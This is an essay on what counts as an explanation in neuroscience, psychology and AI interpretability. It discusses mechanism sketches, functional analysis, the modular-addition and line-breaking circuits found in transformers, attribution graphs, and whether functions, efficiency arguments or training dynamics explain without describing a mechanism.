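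Instead of saying that a nerve cell's membrane "regulates" sodium, we can describe what the parts of its sodium channels do. As the inside of the cell becomes less negative, positive charges in a corkscrew-shaped part of the channel protein are pushed outward, which turns the corkscrew and opens a pore. Hairpin-shaped parts of the protein then move into the pore, where their charges let sodium through and keep other ions out. Sodium flows in because there is more of it outside and because the negative inside of the cell attracts it.

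A reader could go on to ask why like charges repel. Machamer and colleagues argue that every field stops explaining at components it treats as unproblematic for its purposes. Molecular biologists generally stop at molecules and ions, which push, bond and diffuse, and rarely go down to quantum physics. The stopping point differs between fields and can change over time.

This makes the standard achievable, but the rule alone would let neuroscientists stop at "encodes" if they all agreed to treat it as unproblematic. Craver's test for filler terms rules that out, because nobody can yet explain most uses of "encodes" the way chemists can explain bonding when asked.

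### Sketches and schemas

Scientists seldom describe a mechanism in full. Machamer and colleagues call a shortened description a *schema* if a scientist could fill in the parts and activities it omits. "DNA → RNA → protein" is a schema, because biologists know what each arrow stands for. A *sketch* has gaps that nobody can fill yet. The two can look the same on paper, since both may be a few words and arrows.

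A single arrow in a diagram can leave out a lot, as the history of protein synthesis shows. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins from amino acids. It showed where the energy comes from and where in the cell this happens, and it ended with the "incorporation" of the amino acids into the protein. But a protein's properties depend on the order of its amino acids, and the diagram included nothing that could put them in order.

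James Watson suggested in 1954 that RNA puts amino acids in order using holes of different shapes. Each kind of amino acid would fit only one kind of hole, and neighbouring amino acids would then join up. This was wrong. Most of a cell's RNA turned out to be very similar across species with very different DNA, so it was unlikely to have the right holes for all their different proteins. In fact, a messenger RNA carries the order, and smaller transfer RNAs bring the amino acids. Hydrogen bonds between matching bases line up the transfer RNAs along the messenger.

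Machamer and colleagues conclude that a mechanism can make something intelligible even if it is wrong. Watson's holes were more useful than "incorporation" because they had consequences for what the RNA of different species should look like, and those consequences are also why the idea failed.

### Are psychologists' models sketches?

Psychologists often explain an ability by dividing it into simpler ones, a method philosophers call *functional analysis*. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, discusses a well-known example. In 1969 Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers, waited, then showed them one more number and asked whether it had been on the list. They took equally long to answer when the number had been on the list and when it had not.

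Suppose the list has four numbers and each comparison takes 40 milliseconds. Someone who stops at the first match needs an average of 2.5 comparisons, or 100 milliseconds, when the number is on the list, and four comparisons, or 160 milliseconds, when it isn't. Someone who always checks the whole list needs 160 milliseconds either way. Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list. His explanation specifies a sequence of steps, but it leaves out what in the brain holds the list or compares the numbers.

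In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a post announcing the paper, Piccinini explained that a functional analysis omits some of the mechanism's structure, and that adding this structure turns it into a full mechanistic explanation. If so, psychologists and neuroscientists describe the same mechanisms in different amounts of detail.

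Stinson (2013), in *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models*, objects that psychologists don't fill in their models this way. When biologists knew little about how the sodium channel's gate works, they drew it as a blob with a dotted outline. They later proposed specific gates that might swing, slide, twist or pinch shut, and a textbook illustrated twelve possibilities. They eventually found that the gate that shuts off the flow of sodium is a loop of protein that plugs the pore like a ball on a tether.

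Psychologists also used a filter to explain attention. Donald Broadbent proposed in 1958 that people can follow one voice in a crowded room because a filter blocks the others. But people still notice their own name in a conversation they are ignoring, so in 1960 Anne Treisman proposed a filter that turns the other voices down without blocking them. In 1977 Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider added several stages of filtering and a separate route for deliberate attention. Each version fitted the behaviour better than the one before, but none specified what the filter might be made of.

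In 2003 Schneider and a colleague finally drew the boxes of a later model onto a picture of the brain. Stinson argues that such a mapping explains little by itself. Researchers would still have to find out what those brain regions do, in what form they pass on information, and whether their other activities interfere. Besides lacking detail, the flowcharts don't show which parts cause which changes. Some show the order of operations, and others show where data travel.

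This history counts against the idea that psychologists' models gradually turn into mechanisms, but the models may still have been incomplete. Treisman discovered something about what the filter does, but how anything in the head could do it remained an open question.

In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Weiskopf (2011) argues that some models contain elements that no part of the brain could replace. His best example is John Hummel and Irving Biederman's model of how people recognise objects. It builds objects from simple shapes, such as a lamp from a cone above a cylinder. The model keeps track of which features belong to which shape by making the cells for features of the same shape fire at the same moment. It synchronises these cells through "Fast Enabling Links", which carry signals infinitely fast.

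Hummel and Biederman call the assumption that the links have infinite speed clearly incorrect, but they intended to keep the links in later versions of the model. Cells in distant parts of the brain seem to synchronise, so something does the job of the links. Weiskopf argues that it won't be a link of this kind, so the links in the model aren't placeholders for a part that has yet to be found.

He is right that this gap is unusual. But scientists sometimes have to throw away part of a sketch to complete it, as they did with Watson's holes. The fiction also keeps the model from predicting some mistakes people may make. If real signals take time to travel, distant cells may fail to synchronise in some conditions, and people will then misjudge which features go together. To predict when this will happen, someone has to find out how the cells really synchronise.

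Piccinini and Weiskopf argued about this in the comments on Weiskopf's 2014 post *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*. Weiskopf wrote that mechanisms depend on where their parts are, whereas location makes no difference to psychological models. Piccinini replied that a mechanistic model can also leave out spatial relations, which only makes it sketchier. Weiskopf answered that calling these models sketches judges them by a standard they aren't meant to meet. He also warned that if a part can be spread across the whole brain, the claim that psychologists describe mechanisms becomes almost trivial.

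The warning is fair, because calling a model a sketch is informative only if we can say what finding its parts would involve. This is easier in artificial networks, where researchers know every connection and only have to work out which groups carry out which steps.

### Addition on a clock

A small network trained to add could be described as "processing arithmetic information". In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues replaced this kind of description with an algorithm. They trained a single-layer transformer to do modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Their clock had 113 hours, but the method is easier to follow with twelve.

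Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock. Each hour is 30° of the circle, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. Their sum is 420°, or one full turn plus 60°. To find the answer, the network gives each hour c the score cos(60° − 30°c). The score is 1 for c = 2, about 0.87 for the neighbouring hours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, on the opposite side of the clock.

| Step | On the 12-hour clock | Part of the network |
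|---|---|---|
| Place each number on a circle | 270° and 150° | The embedding, a table that turns each input into a list of numbers |
| Combine the two positions | 60° | The attention heads, which bring together information from different inputs, and a layer of 512 units |
| Score every possible answer | cos(60° − 30°c) | The output weights |

The network doesn't store angles as such. It stores each position as a cosine and a sine, which are 0 and −1 for 270°, and about −0.87 and 0.5 for 150°. Two rules from school trigonometry then give the position of the sum:

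cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°. The last step needs only a weighted sum, because cos(60° − 30°c) equals 0.5 × cos(30°c) + 0.87 × sin(30°c), and cos(30°c) and sin(30°c) can be fixed weights for each hour.

On a 113-hour clock, the right answer scores only about 0.0015 more than the next-best answer, so a small error could change the result. The network avoids this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On the 12-hour clock, we could add a second circle on which each hour is 150°. The hours next to the right answer score 0.87 on the first circle but −0.87 on the second, for a total of 0. The right answer now scores 2 and the next-best answers, two hours away, score 1, so the lead grows from 0.13 to 1. Nanda and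 colleagues' main network used five circles out of a possible 56.

They had several kinds of evidence for this account:

- The embedding consisted almost entirely of waves with a few frequencies, as it should if it places numbers on a few circles.
- More than four fifths of the 512 units closely followed a combination of sines and cosines from a single circle.
- The output weights that read from these units used almost only the sines and cosines of the five circles.
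- Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made its answers worse, while removing other frequencies slightly improved them.

The account also explained why the network took so long to succeed on new sums. It was trained on only 30% of the possible sums. It soon got those right but failed on the others, which it learned only after thousands more rounds of training. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies at different stages of training and showed that the circles had been developing gradually while the network still failed on new sums. Its results on those sums improved suddenly only when training had removed what it had memorised.

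### Another way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some transformers solve the same task by averaging the two positions instead of multiplying their sines and cosines. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of the straight line between 9 and 5 lies at an angle of 210°. Doubling this gives 420°, or 60° again.

This method has a weakness. The point halfway between 9 and 3 is the centre of the clock, which has no direction, so the network has to rely on other circles where the two numbers aren't opposite each other. Researchers can therefore tell the methods apart, because a network that averages is less confident about some pairs of numbers than about others with the same sum. "Performs modular addition" is true of both kinds of network, but the clock algorithm is false of one of them. (In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that both methods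 are versions of one more abstract algorithm.)

Even these accounts left a step unexplained. The units in the middle layer add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero, which isn't multiplication, and Nanda and colleagues showed only that the results were approximately right. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Chun Hei Yip and colleagues explained this step for a network that averages. They found that each unit contributes something like the area of one thin rectangle, and that together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve, which equals the value the network needs. This explanation ends with adding, multiplying and replacing negative numbers with zero, operations that people who work on neural networks already understand.

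How large language models do ordinary addition is less settled. Researchers have found that these models also arrange numbers periodically, along a helix. But the steps the models follow are harder to establish, because researchers using a flexible enough alignment map can find a carrying step that a model doesn't seem to use.

### Graphs that mark their own gaps

Nanda and colleagues studied one layer trained for one purpose, but a language model has many layers, and any of its units may take part in thousands of tasks. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, introduced a way to trace how such a model gets from a particular prompt to its next word.

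They first train a *replacement model*, which keeps the original's attention heads but replaces the layers of units between them with a more interpretable component, a *cross-layer transcoder*. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has many features, only a few of which are active at once. But it learns to reproduce the original layers' output, and a feature in one layer can contribute directly to the output of all later layers.

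The replacement is imperfect, so the team adds a correction for each prompt. If part of a layer's output should be 5 and the active features produce only 4.2, an *error node* supplies the missing 0.8. The team also holds the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their values from the original model. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

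Fixing the attention also makes it simple to calculate how features affect one another. If a feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.6, it contributes 1.2 to the later one. The team calculates these contributions, discards those that matter little to the output, and draws the rest as an *attribution graph*, with features as nodes and contributions as arrows.

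Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nobody knows what produced the missing amounts. They resemble the black boxes in a mechanism sketch, but each comes with a measure of how much it contributes. Psychologists' flowcharts have no such measure. Broadbent's diagram, for example, doesn't show how much of a person's attention it leaves out.

Without corrections, the largest replacement model for the 18-layer language model in *Circuit Tracing* predicted the same most likely next word, or piece of a word, as the original on 50% of prompts. This figure is hard to interpret because the replacement might reach the same word by a different route, and it might still be mostly right on prompts where its prediction differs. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues estimated more informally that the graphs provided satisfying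 insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

The original graphs also didn't explain why attention heads look where they do. If a model answers a question by looking back at the right name in a story, a graph could show what the model did with the name but not why it looked there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly fills this gap by explaining where a head looks in terms of pairs of features, one at the position it looks from and one at the position it looks to.

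Anthropic open-sourced the method in May 2025. Its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. The software, *circuit-tracer*, lets users set features to any value and see whether the output changes as the graph implies. Researchers from five organisations have since replicated and extended the work. In their introduction to the results, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare this research to biology, because AI models, like organisms, have mechanisms that nobody deliberately programmed.

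Each graph describes what happened on one prompt. A schema, in Machamer and colleagues' terms, describes a type of mechanism and has to hold for many cases. To get from a graph to a schema, researchers have to find out what stays the same when the prompt changes.

### How a language model finds the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a modestly spatial task. Emails, source code and old documents often have lines of a fixed maximum width. When Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues such a text, it can start new lines in the right places, usually by the third line, whether lines are 15 characters wide or 150. It receives the text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, with no image of the page and no statement of how many characters each token has.

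We could say that the model processes spatial information about the text. In the team's main example, lines can have up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight remain, so the model starts a new line. To do this, it needs the number of characters so far, the maximum line width, the difference between the two, and the length of the next word. The team looked for each of these quantities in the network and for the operations that connect them.

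The model starts counting the characters in a line with attention heads in its first layer. For the first few tokens, these heads attend to the start of the line, and after that they spread their attention over recent tokens. From this, each head roughly estimates the number of tokens so far and multiplies it by about four, the average number of characters per token. It then corrects the result if recent tokens were longer or shorter than average. Different heads cover different stretches of the line. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the character count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%.

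**Storing the count.** The network's average activity for counts from 1 to 150 forms a curve that twists through six dimensions. (The "manifolds" of the title are curves like this one.) Ten features divide the curve into overlapping stretches. For example, one responds between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65. The team compares these features to place cells. The team could also predict the count from a single direction in the activity, with a regression that accounted for 98.5% of the variation. Anyone who accepted the decoder's dictum might have wrongly concluded from this that the model stores the count along a straight line.

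To tell 41 from 42 reliably, the model needs some distance between them. Along a straight line, 150 such steps would make the activity for the last count enormous compared with the first. A curve can keep the counts far enough apart while the total amount of activity stays about the same.

**Comparing the count with the width.** The curve also helps the model detect when the end of the line is near. An attention head compares two lists of numbers by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could only calculate something like 42 × 50, which grows with both and doesn't peak near the end of the line.

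A circle shows how a curve solves this. Suppose each character takes up 2° of the circle, so that a count of 42 is at 84° and a width of 50 is at 100°. A head turns the count forward by 10°, to 94°, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the turned count and the width. The cosine is highest when the original count is five characters short of the width, and the same turn works for a width of 80 or 120.

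Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves. These heads lined up each count with a slightly larger width, but a randomly chosen head in the same layer did not. One head would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model uses several that turn the curve by different amounts. Their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter.

**Deciding.** Late in the network, the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. On a graph with one quantity on each axis, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't, so a weighted sum is enough to make the decision. On real text, this boundary distinguished the places where a new line should start from the others with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some errors arose because the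 model hadn't correctly predicted the next word.

### Testing the account

To test whether the model uses these quantities, the team changed them. When they removed the directions that carry the character count in an early layer, the model's predictions became much worse where a new line should start but changed little elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, they also replaced the average activity for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Making this replacement only in the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model started a new line. They could also control this decision by changing the model's representation of how many characters remained.

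A more surprising test used another behavior of the counting heads. In files that record changes to computer code, some of these heads look back at the symbol "@@" instead of at the start of the line, which makes sense because the text to be counted can begin after the symbol. The team reasoned that "@@" might make the heads look in the wrong place in ordinary prose, so they inserted it into the example without changing the length of the line. The heads did look at it, and the model, which had given a new line a probability of 0.79, no longer reliably predicted one.

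They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most only moderately lowered the probability of a new line, which usually remained the most likely prediction. The few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly symbols from code, and pairs that diverted more of the counting heads' attention tended to disrupt it more. This is good evidence for the account, because nobody would have expected "@@" to affect line breaks from knowing only that the model keeps track of its position. The test is imperfect because almost any inserted pair had some effect.

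The account of how the model compares the count with the width is a schema by Machamer and colleagues' standard, because it names the parts and operations, applies to any width and stops at multiplication and addition. The account of where the width comes from is still partly a sketch. The model seems to count the characters between line breaks, but the team doesn't know how it combines the lengths of earlier lines when they differ. It might use the longest, or an average that favours recent ones. The team also didn't study how the model handles next words of several tokens or uncertainty about its count, and they describe the choice of the next word only in terms of features.

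The team needed more than the idea of "position" to get this far. They began with probes and patching but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they hadn't separated the character count from the line width, and they didn't expect the model to store the width only at line breaks. An attribution graph gave them the first useful list of variables, but it also broke a simple rotation into interactions between many separate features, which they call a "complexity tax". They could avoid it here only because they knew how to describe the curve.

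Outside researchers can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights, but they can look for the same curves in models whose weights are public. *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs* follows Gurnee and colleagues' procedure with such models and reports features that, as in Haiku, respond most strongly at particular positions in a line and more weakly on either side. The automatically generated labels for these features often did not describe their role in counting.

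## Deciding whether a description without a mechanism explains

The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines identifies the parts and operations involved, but researchers have no comparable account of most of what brains and language models do. They may know what a system works out, or why that is useful, without knowing how the system does it. If only mechanisms explain, then "the hippocampus works out the rat's position from its speed and heading" is still a placeholder, though a more detailed one than "the hippocampus processes spatial information".

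### An equation for wagging fingers

Point both index fingers forward and wag them from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers. If you keep speeding up, your fingers will suddenly switch to moving in mirror image, both inwards and then both outwards. In 1985 Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and H. Bunz published an equation for this. It uses φ for the gap between the two fingers' positions in their cycles, which is 0° for mirror-image movement and 180° for parallel movement:

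rate of change of φ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

A small deviation from 180° grows or shrinks at a rate of (a − 4b) times its size. If a and b are both 1, this factor is −3, so deviations die out and the fingers stay parallel. The model assumes that b falls relative to a as the fingers speed up. If a is still 1 when b reaches 0.2, the factor is +0.2, so deviations grow and the fingers switch.

Kaplan and Craver (2011) test their view on this equation in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. They hold that a model explains something, rather than redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. Neither a nor b stands for a muscle, a nerve or a brain area, so on this view the equation only describes the switch. It correctly predicts that the fingers will wobble more just before they switch, but for Kaplan and Craver a model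 can predict something without explaining it, as the speedometer's needle does with a car's speed.

They have a good reason for this view. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, wants to separate models that explain from those that only describe or predict accurately. Otherwise, we might mistake one way of producing a behaviour for the way a brain produces it.

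### Explaining by naming a function

When a chair turns, its image on the retina keeps changing shape, but we see a solid chair. In 1979 Shimon Ullman proposed that the visual system takes three views of four points that don't lie in one plane and computes the only rigid arrangement that fits all three. Most objects keep their shape as they move, so this arrangement is usually the real one.

In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Egan (2017) argues that Ullman's theory explains how people see shape in motion, although scientists know little about the neurons involved. The theory specifies a mathematical function and a fact about the world that makes computing it useful. It also accounts for failures, because the method should go wrong when the moving object bends.

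Egan thinks we learn a lot from such a theory because we already understand the mathematics. A pocket calculator and a person probably add in very different ways, but if we know that both add, we can predict their answers to sums nobody has given them before. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro has complained that generalisations about things that work differently inside are "numbingly dull", like the observation that all mousetraps catch mice. Egan replies that if we know something is an adder, we know what it will do over an enormous range of inputs. Everyday explanations leave out the mechanism too, as when we explain a forest fire by saying someone started it deliberately, without describing the chemistry of burning wood.

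A critic could reply that the function only summarises the behaviour, as Kepler's laws summarise how planets move. Egan answers that planets don't compute Kepler's laws, whereas the visual system is supposed to produce its behaviour *by* computing the function. This is a real difference, but it commits her to a claim about the system's internal states. Putnam used a rock to show how easily we can match states with a computation if we may choose any labels. So Egan also needs some evidence about the internal states, though less than Kaplan and Craver ask for.

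Kaplan's treatment of another model shows how much he requires of an explanation. To find where an object is relative to the body, the brain has to combine the direction of the eyes with the position of the image on the retina. If your head faces forward, your eyes point 20° to the right and the object appears 10° to the left of where you are looking, the object is 10° to your right. In 1988 David Zipser and Richard Andersen modelled this with a small network and suggested which neurons in the parietal cortex perform the same task. According to Egan, Kaplan denies that the model explains how the brain does it, because the network's internal units are hard to match with real neurons and rival models also have some support. That is a fair verdict on the network, but whichever model is right, the brain still has to combine the two angles. Knowing this, we can predict which mistakes a person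 will make if their brain misjudges the direction of their eyes.

The dispute is sharpest where scientists do know something about the mechanism. People can hold their eyes still for 20 seconds or more in complete darkness. A network in the brainstem seems to make this possible by receiving brief signals about the eyes' velocity and keeping a running total, which in mathematical terms makes it an integrator. For example, a movement of 400° per second for 0.025 seconds adds 10°, and a movement back at 200° per second for 0.02 seconds subtracts 4°, which leaves the eyes 6° from where they started. In Sebastian Seung's model of the network, every unit is connected to every other, and only the activity of the whole network represents the position of the eyes.

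Kaplan requires a model's variables to correspond to "identifiable components, activities, and organizational features" of the mechanism. Egan objects that the integrator model fails this requirement because a whole network isn't a component of itself. Kaplan could count the whole network's activity as one of the "activities", but Egan thinks the requirement would then demand only that something in the brain carries out the computation. Kaplan has told her that only some variables need to match components, which allows for partial explanations.

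With that concession, the two positions are closer than they first seem. A hypothetical one-cell integrator shows what each kind of description adds. If the cell feeds all its output back to itself, a value of 10 stays at 10. If the connection weakens and returns only 90%, the value falls to 9, then 8.1, and so on, and the eyes drift back towards the centre. Someone who knows only that the cell integrates can predict where the eyes will be after any series of movements, as long as nothing is damaged, but they need to know about the feedback to predict the drift.

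### Why a brain might use a particular code

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta defends a different kind of explanation without a mechanism, an explanation of why a way of coding is efficient. Her main example is *normalisation*, which divides a cell's response by the total activity of a group of cells around it. Suppose a dim scene drives two visual cells at strengths of 2 and 6. In light twice as bright, these become 4 and 12, so both cells signal the same change in the lighting. Dividing each response by their total gives 0.25 and 0.75 at both light levels.

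Neuroscientists have found signs of normalisation in several senses and brain areas, and they suspect that different circuits carry it out. Chirimuuta argued in 2014 that we can explain why cells normalise without describing any of these circuits. The firing rates of neighbouring cells tend to rise and fall together, and the division in normalisation removes this shared variation. Each cell has a limited range of firing rates, so it is wasteful for many cells to signal the same information. This explanation can leave out the circuits because it holds whichever circuits carry out the division.

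A mechanist can answer that efficiency explains why brains have this code but not how they produce it. As Egan notes, Kaplan accepts that something's causal history can explain why it occurs. Efficiency could be part of that history if evolution, or learning during an animal's lifetime, favoured efficient codes. This seems right, so an efficiency explanation needs evidence that evolution or learning did favour such codes, since a code can be efficient by luck. But a mechanist who answers this way also concedes Chirimuuta's main point, that even a complete diagram of the circuits wouldn't tell us why so many different ones perform division.

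Chirimuuta also treats the comparison of brains with computers as a useful simplification. A neuroscientist who describes a cell as dividing one number by another ignores most of the cell's chemistry. Leaving the chemistry out makes the cell easier to study, but it doesn't follow that the brain is literally a computer.

### Tools from computer science

Richmond, in *How Computation Explains*, thinks we can ignore whether the brain is a computer, just as engineers who model traffic as a fluid can ignore whether traffic is one. Cognitive scientists have borrowed methods from computer science for describing a process as a series of steps and for building complex operations out of simple ones.

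One of his examples is colour vision. Suppose a reddish light drives the eye's long-wavelength cones at a strength of 6 and its medium-wavelength cones at 3, while a greenish light drives them at 4 and 5. If later cells added the two signals, both lights would give 9 and look the same. If they subtracted the second from the first, the lights would give 3 and −1. Researchers can test which calculation the cells perform, whether or not the retina counts as a computer.

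Richmond takes the same approach to "represents" in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* The Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device, contains a pin that moves in a slot. Researchers say this part represents the moon's uneven motion across the sky. That description gives them a model of how the part should move, and they can check whether it moves that way.

Richmond counts a computational explanation as successful only if it accurately describes the causes of the behaviour, so being useful, as phlogiston was to chemists, is not enough. He says that a neuroscientist who claimed support for her model of memory merely because the brain had *some* mapping to it would be "laughed out of the lab meeting". So Richmond drops the question of what a computer is but keeps much of what Kaplan and Craver want.

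### Asking what would have happened

In 2003 the philosopher James Woodward proposed that an explanation should let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. This idea suits both sides. Mechanists want to know about parts so they can tell what happens when a part changes, and Egan values functions because they lead to predictions well beyond the observed data.

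A practical test is whether we can use a description to predict what would happen if something changed, in cases beyond the data it was fitted to. The table applies this test to some descriptions of brains and thermostats.

| Description | A question it answers | A question it doesn't answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The hippocampus processes spatial information | What if we removed the hippocampus? The rat would probably get lost. | What if the rat walked further in the dark? |
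| The hippocampus works out position from speed and heading | What if the rat walked further in the dark? Its errors would build up. | What if we silenced half of the cells? |
| Visual cells divide by their neighbours' activity to avoid repetition | What if neighbouring cells no longer rose and fell together? Division would lose its advantage. | What if a drug blocked some of the connections? |
| The thermostat keeps the room at 20°C | What if the night were colder? The heater would run for longer. | What if someone held a candle under the gauge? |
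| The thermostat turns on the heater when its gauge reads below 20°C | What if someone held a candle under the gauge? The heater would stay off and the room would cool. | What if the wire corroded? |

"The hippocampus processes spatial information" answers only one question, and it does so by naming the hippocampus. Replacing "processes" with another verb would make no difference. The next description doesn't mention any cells, but it makes a claim about errors that could be wrong. Whether the hippocampus does this calculation is a separate question. The efficient coding model also passes, because it implies that animals whose neighbouring cells receive unrelated signals should normalise less, provided that evolution or learning adjusts the code to the signals.

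The amount of detail we need depends on the question, as the thermostat example shows. "Keeps the room at 20°C" is enough to answer a question about a cold night, but it gives the wrong answer about the candle. The last description gives the right answer about the candle without specifying what the gauge is made of.

Explanation comes in degrees on this test, and the finger equation explains more than Kaplan and Craver would allow. We can work out from the equation what happens if someone moves faster, and why the change is sudden. But it doesn't cover an injured nerve or a weak muscle, so it is a thin explanation. Kaplan and Craver could still call it a description, but we would agree with them about which questions it leaves open.

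### Explaining a network by its training

With artificial networks, researchers can also ask how a network came to be the way it is. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the network's architecture, its data, its task and the rule that updates its weights determine the result of training. Researchers know all four and can follow every weight as it changes.

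A small example shows how this can explain something without describing the finished network. Suppose two networks each multiply their input by one weight and then by another. The first has to learn to multiply by 4 and the second by 1. All the weights start at 0.1, so both networks begin by multiplying by 0.01. At each step, training raises each weight by a tenth of the other weight times the remaining error. After one step, the weights are about 0.14 in the first network and 0.11 in the second. The first network gets halfway to its target after 9 steps and the second after 24.

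In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, for the same reason, larger networks of this type learn the strongest patterns in their data first. If we weakened a strong pattern, the network should learn it later. This account passes the test, although it doesn't explain how a trained network recognises anything.

Simon and colleagues argue that results like this are coming together into a theory they call *learning mechanics*. Some of its findings are simple laws. Training is like walking down to the bottom of a valley. With a step size of 0.01 and a curvature of 100, one step lands exactly at the bottom. At a curvature of 200, each step overshoots to the same height on the other side, and at 300 the distance from the bottom doubles with every step. When researchers train real networks on all their data at once, the curvature typically rises to about 2 divided by the step size, or 200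 in this example, and then stays close to that. With a step size of 0.02, it should level off near 100.

Researchers partly understand why the curvature stops rising. The overshooting pushes the network towards regions where the curvature is lower. They can't yet explain quantitatively why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

Another kind of law predicts how a network's errors decline with more data, computing power or weights. If ten times as much data reduces the error by 20%, another tenfold increase should reduce the remaining error by about 20%. These *scaling laws* are useful for planning, but they resemble the finger equation because they are mostly limited to the quantities that researchers fitted them to. Nobody can reliably calculate the 20% from the data and the architecture alone. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's and Boyle's laws, which scientists discovered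 long before they could explain them.

Sceptics doubt that such a theory will ever exist, since researchers have looked for one for decades and large language models are far more complicated than anything existing theory covers. Simon and colleagues reply that many of the phenomena appeared only in recent years, and that partial theories already help. For example, engineers can tune the training settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. These are good reasons to expect progress, but the most widely used solvable models are still very different from large language models. They are either networks that can only compute weighted sums of their inputs or networks whose internal features hardly change during training. Simon and colleagues also list formally defining a "feature" as an open problem.

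Some researchers compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and hope that training will explain a network's mechanisms as evolution explains an animal's organs. But explaining how training produced a mechanism can't replace describing the mechanism. Some networks that learned to add hours on a clock multiply sines and cosines, and others average positions. Someone who knew only the task and the data could not tell which method a given network uses.

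### What counts as mechanistic interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who think that every network has one true explanation, propose four criteria for explanations in mechanistic interpretability. An explanation must be about the network itself, not a larger system such as a chatbot with search tools. It must be *ontic*, meaning that it refers to things that really exist, so a push from the aether can't explain why a pen fell off a desk. It must also go from cause to effect step by step without gaps, and it must be falsifiable.

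These criteria exclude most of the explanations in this section. One example from Ayonrinde and Jaburi is that a heart exists to pump blood, which states a purpose but no steps. The criteria also exclude explanations by a general law, such as that a metal rod expanded because all metals expand when heated. By the same reasoning, "this network adds on a clock" would not qualify, and neither would an efficiency explanation like Chirimuuta's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't claim that the excluded explanations are worthless. They only want to keep the name for one kind of work.

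Meeting the criteria isn't enough for a good explanation either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a full record of a network's arithmetic on one input amounts to a proof that the network gives the output it does, but it is no more illuminating than a list of weights.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists further virtues for comparing explanations. One is *fruitfulness*, or success with data that nobody had when the explanation was devised, which is close to the "what if" test. Another is being hard to vary, which means that supporters can't easily adjust the explanation to fit a surprising result. Some chemists adjusted phlogiston theory in this way by giving phlogiston negative weight. The paper even counts an appeal to general laws as a virtue, though a law alone would not meet its four criteria.

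The criterion that explanations be ontic is the hardest to apply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that it excludes an account of grokking that Vikrant Varma and colleagues published in 2023, because the account relies on a hypothesised quantity, the efficiency of a method. Varma and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on large weights. Memorising more sums takes larger weights, but a general method for adding needs the same size of weights however many sums there are. The general method therefore needs smaller weights than memorising only when there are enough training sums. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had learned to add would return to memorising if they continued training it on far fewer sums. The networks did so, and could no longer answer new sums.

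## Judging the labels put on the insides of AI models

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria apply to explanations that go from cause to effect. But researchers often just attach a name, such as "deception", to one direction in a large language model's activity, and other people then reason from the name.

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised an older version of this habit, in which programmers named parts of their programs after what they hoped the parts would do. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". In his main example, quoted in Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of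 understanding.

Suppose a routine called UNDERSTAND searches a message for the first word that appears in a list, then prints the reply stored beside that word. If someone types "I am hungry", the program offers to find a restaurant. It makes the same offer if they type "I am not hungry", because the search finds the same word. The name UNDERSTAND makes it tempting to say that the program understood the message. If the routine were called G0034, we would have to base our description on the search and the stored reply, which are enough to predict both offers.

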